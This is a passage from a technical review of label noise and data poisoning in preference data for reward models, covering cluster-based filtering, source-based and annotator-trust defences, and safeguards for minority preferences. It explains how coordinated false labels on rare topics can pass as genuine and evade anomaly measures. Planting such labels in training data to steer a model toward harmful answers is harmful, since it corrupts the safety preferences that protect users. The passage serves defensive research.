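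DBSCAN also counts nearby points rather than measuring the share that agree. With a 20% flip rate, an everyday topic with 240 pairs contains 48 flips, as many as there are correct labels on the rare topic. If those flips lie close together, DBSCAN will find a cluster of errors as large as the genuine one. This problem hardly arose in GraSP's synthetic test because there were only about 15 flipped training points per class.

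Points that DBSCAN labels as noise are not necessarily errors. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) re-clustered the students DBSCAN had labeled as noise and found at least two distinct, coherent groups. *Mining the Minoria* (2024) reports that standard clustering failed to find under-represented groups in census and criminal-justice data. The paper's alternative method did better, but it works only for groups that a straight boundary can nearly separate from the rest.

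### When errors outnumber the group

In the example, flips outnumber the rare pairs by 33 to one. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) proves what a method can still recover in such cases. The paper assumes that the data contain $k$ genuine groups, where group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$, and that an adversary who knows the groups and the algorithm adds a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers. The aim is to estimate the mean of every genuine group.

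When outliers are much rarer than the smallest group, a method can return exactly $k$ means. When they are more common, the adversary can arrange them into false groups that look just like the smallest genuine one. A list of only $k$ means might then include a false group and leave out a real one. To be sure of covering every genuine group, the list needs at least

$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_i w_i}$$

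entries. If an adversary controlled 20% of the data and the smallest group made up 0.6%, the list would need about 33 extra entries. Someone would still have to find out which of the small groups was genuine, but examining 34 groups is much less work than examining 2,000 labels.

The algorithm first divides the data into overlapping sets, so that nearly all of each genuine group lies in one set with few points from other groups. Within each set, it tries many guesses for the group's share of the points, computes candidate means for each guess, and drops candidates with too few points nearby. The final list is close to the shortest possible. For normally distributed groups with equal spread in all directions, it contains an estimate of each mean with an error of at most a constant times

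$$\sqrt{\log\frac{\varepsilon + w_i}{w_i}}$$

standard deviations. Dmitriev and colleagues also show that reducing this error much further would require a far longer list.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The groups must be far apart, and the user must supply a lower limit on their size. The theorem also requires a number of observations that grows as a power of the number of dimensions, and the exponent rises as the smallest group shrinks. For embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, that is probably far more observations than any preference dataset contains.

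The experiments used only simulated data, with seven groups in 100 dimensions. Each group made up between 2% and 30% of the data, and outliers made up 12%. The method matched or outperformed DBSCAN and k-means. In the main comparison, each method could return ten means. A worst-case adversary would have made 13 necessary, so the simulated attacks were milder than those the theorem allows.

### Coordinated false labels

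If someone plants 60 labels on one topic, all favouring the more harmful response, each planted label agrees with its neighbours, and DBSCAN finds a dense cluster, as it would for a genuine preference. Agreement among neighbours can therefore distinguish concentrated labels from scattered ones, but not a sincere group from a coordinated one. An effective attack may also be no larger than a genuine minority. Shi and colleagues cite attacks that needed only 0.3 to 0.5% of the data, which would be 30 to 50 pairs out of 10,000.

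Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem because, as *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) explains, an attacker can use any anomaly measure to create data that score as normal on it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, finds that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against planted examples that look statistically ordinary.

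One can also treat very close agreement as suspicious. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) does this for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may plant several texts that support the same false answer. In one setting, the method cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, but only 19.2% of answers were correct when there was no attack. The corresponding figures for a rival defence were 31.3% and 29.9%. Applied to preference labels, the same rule could penalise a small group because its members agree.

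Rare topics are especially vulnerable because an attacker needs few labels to form a local majority. If 60 genuine labels cover drug interactions, 61 false ones outnumber them while making up only 0.6% of the dataset. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that receives feedback from many evaluators, most of whom may be hostile in certain contexts. The paper proves that no way of combining the feedback can reveal the truth in those contexts, and that outside checks are necessary and sufficient to do so.

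### Knowing where labels came from

Records of who supplied each label can reveal coordination that isn't visible in the labels alone. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group training data by source, such as a user account or a device. They leave out one source at a time, retrain a classifier, and drop the source if accuracy on trusted data improves. Testing whole sources makes the damage easier to see than testing single examples and requires far fewer training runs.

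When no trusted data exist, they hold back half of each source's data for evaluation and exclude a source's own data when judging it, because its planted labels would count in its favour. In a small simulation, removing a bad source lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78% when the evaluation set included that source's data, and raised it to 93% when the set excluded them. The method assumes that an attacker controls only some of the sources.

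This safeguard also works against a lone expert. If one pharmacist supplies all 60 labels on drug interactions, excluding the pharmacist's data leaves no evaluation pairs on that topic. The evaluation then measures only how the pharmacist's labels affect accuracy on other topics, and the method will drop them if they make the model slightly too cautious there.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate how far to trust each annotator while training a separate reward model for simulated robots. If $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward between two recorded movements, annotator $k$ prefers the one with reward higher by $\Delta R$ with probability

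$$\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R).$$

The trust value $\alpha_k$ is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for one who guesses, and negative for one who consistently chooses the worse option. A negative value reverses the annotator's labels, so even a hostile annotator's labels become useful. The method requires a record of who gave each label but doesn't require two people to label the same pair.

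Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which side is honest. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones, and in simulations where this was true, the method chose the right side about 99% of the time. A sincere annotator with opposite tastes would also get a negative trust value, and the model would then learn the reverse of what that person wants. Each person has a single trust value for all topics, so an annotator who differs from others only on one rare topic would probably keep a positive value.

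Annotators may also exaggerate to get their way. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that under existing methods, including some designed to respect diverse preferences, one strategic annotator can pull a policy arbitrarily far from what benefits the group. They propose a cautious median of the estimates from different annotators, which gives annotators little reason to lie if the data cover the relevant policies well. But they also prove that any method that fully removes this incentive can do $k$ times worse than the best policy in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of annotators.

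Source records also help after a failure. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tracing a model's error to the training examples that caused it, and then to their source if logs exist. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes cryptographic checks on where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. These checks would catch labels changed in storage, but not false labels submitted from a genuine account.

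### Noise-robust training and small groups

Methods that keep every label can still serve small groups badly. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, compares such methods with a classifier that memorises its noisy labels, meaning that its predictions for each example match the proportions of labels recorded for it. One of these methods, loss correction, adjusts the loss for a known flip rate, as rDPO does. It very probably improves on memorising for an example that appears many times, but has a non-negligible chance of doing worse for one that appears only a few times. Liu proves the same for peer loss, which doesn't require knowing the flip rate.

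A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a share $s$ of an example's labels is correct and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the corrected share is

$$\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose an example has three labels and the flip rate is 20%. If two labels are right, the correction raises the probability of the right answer from 67% to 78%. If two are wrong, which happens 9.6% of the time, it lowers that probability from 33% to 22%. The correction still helps slightly on average, from 80% to 83%. With 60 labels, a wrong majority practically never occurs.

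Liu also shows that the damage from memorising an example's noisy labels can grow with the square of how often the example appears. Common examples can therefore account for most of the improvement in overall accuracy, even if accuracy falls on some rare ones.

Experiments on images also show unequal effects. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested three noise-aware methods on a dataset with two groups, the smaller making up 30%. The match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies stayed stable for the larger group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but was sensitive even to low error rates for the smaller group. A much smaller group, such as one making up 0.6% of the data, might well fare worse.

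In *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on 100 classes, with 20% of the labels flipped. The most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, reduced accuracy to almost zero on classes where ordinary training achieved less than 50%, and improved it on the others. Peer loss tended to do the reverse. So the harm to a group depends on the method as well as the group's size.

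All of this evidence comes from classification, and safety preferences may not behave like the rarest images. In a test by Afsharrad and colleagues, random labels reduced a reward model's accuracy less on safety than on reasoning. A broad safety category may have many clear examples even if a particular danger has only a few.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

People can check some of the labels that a model's scores contradict. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this for labels produced by a language model. It trains a reward model on those labels and ranks all the pairs by margin. Labels at the top are usually right, and those near the bottom are often wrong. People relabel a batch of pairs from the low end, and the next reward model is trained on several copies of each human label together with the machine labels that look reliable. The process repeats for up to five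 rounds.

With GPT-4o as the first labeller, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on Reddit summaries with 7%. The HH-RLHF figure is surprisingly high, given that researchers and the original annotators agreed on only 63% of pairs. The test labels may have been more consistent than the original ones. Repeating the process without human labels brought almost no improvement.

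Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained DPO policies on the relabeled data. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies with the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
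| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to relabel clearly worked better than choosing at random. The method is weakest for minorities at the very bottom of the ranking, where RLTHF reverses labels without human review. If GPT-4o labels the drug-interaction pairs correctly but the reward model has learned to score direct answers higher, RLTHF could reverse those correct labels. Having people check a sample of the automatic reversals on each topic would reduce this risk with little extra work.

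### Keeping a minimum weight

A developer could instead set a minimum weight $f$ for every label. There seems to be no direct test of this on preference labels, but the example gives an idea of how high $f$ would need to be. Suppose the model prefers direct answers everywhere, so every label favoring the safety question gets weight $f$ and every other label gets a weight of one. On the rare topic, the 48 correct labels then have a total weight of $48f$ and the 12 flipped labels a total of 12, so the correct labels outweigh the errors only if $f$ is above 0.25.

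For a general flip rate $\varepsilon$, the floor has to exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The last column shows the weight the flips would still have at that floor, as a fraction of the weight on everyday pairs.

| Flip rate | Floor needed | Flips' share of everyday weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 15.5% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 30.8% |

At a flip rate of 20%, a floor slightly above 0.25 would protect the rare preference and still remove most of the flips' influence, but at 40%, a floor high enough to protect the preference would remove little of that influence. The calculation assumes that the model can learn the rare topic separately. If it can't, the everyday labels will determine which preference it learns on that topic, whatever the floor.

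The closest tested remedy is a penalty that Wei and colleagues add to the loss when accuracy in one group differs from the overall average. It improved accuracy on rare groups and overall when combined with certain robust methods. When the groups are unknown, k-means can find groups to use, though it may miss the ones that matter. The penalty also measures accuracy against the noisy labels, so raising accuracy in a small group with many errors can mean fitting those errors.

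### Planting errors and a minority together

To test whether a method separates errors from minority examples, an experimenter has to plant both and count how many of each it removes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports results by group, but without planting flipped labels. Its method flags training images whose classification is fragile after training. On Waterbirds, it flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two common groups. The paper uses the flags to give minority examples more weight. Deleting the flagged images as errors would remove 169 of the 240 minority examples.

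*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) has much of what a test on preferences would need. It simulates users with different goals who compare recorded behaviour, then adds several kinds of error, including shortsighted judgements and random flips. Because the simulation sets each user's true preference, an experimenter could count separately how many errors and how many unusual but correct labels a method removes.

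Separate counts are essential because an overall error rate hides what happens on rare topics. In the example, deleting all 48 correct labels on drug interactions would raise the overall share of correct labels lost by only 0.6 percentage points. One group of 48 is also too small for a precise estimate, so the experiment would need several rare topics.

The test should also include a coordinated false group that matches a genuine one in size and in how closely its labels agree. If the two groups also have similar features, a method that uses only features and labels has no basis for keeping one and removing the other. Running the test with and without the annotators' identities would measure how much those identities help.
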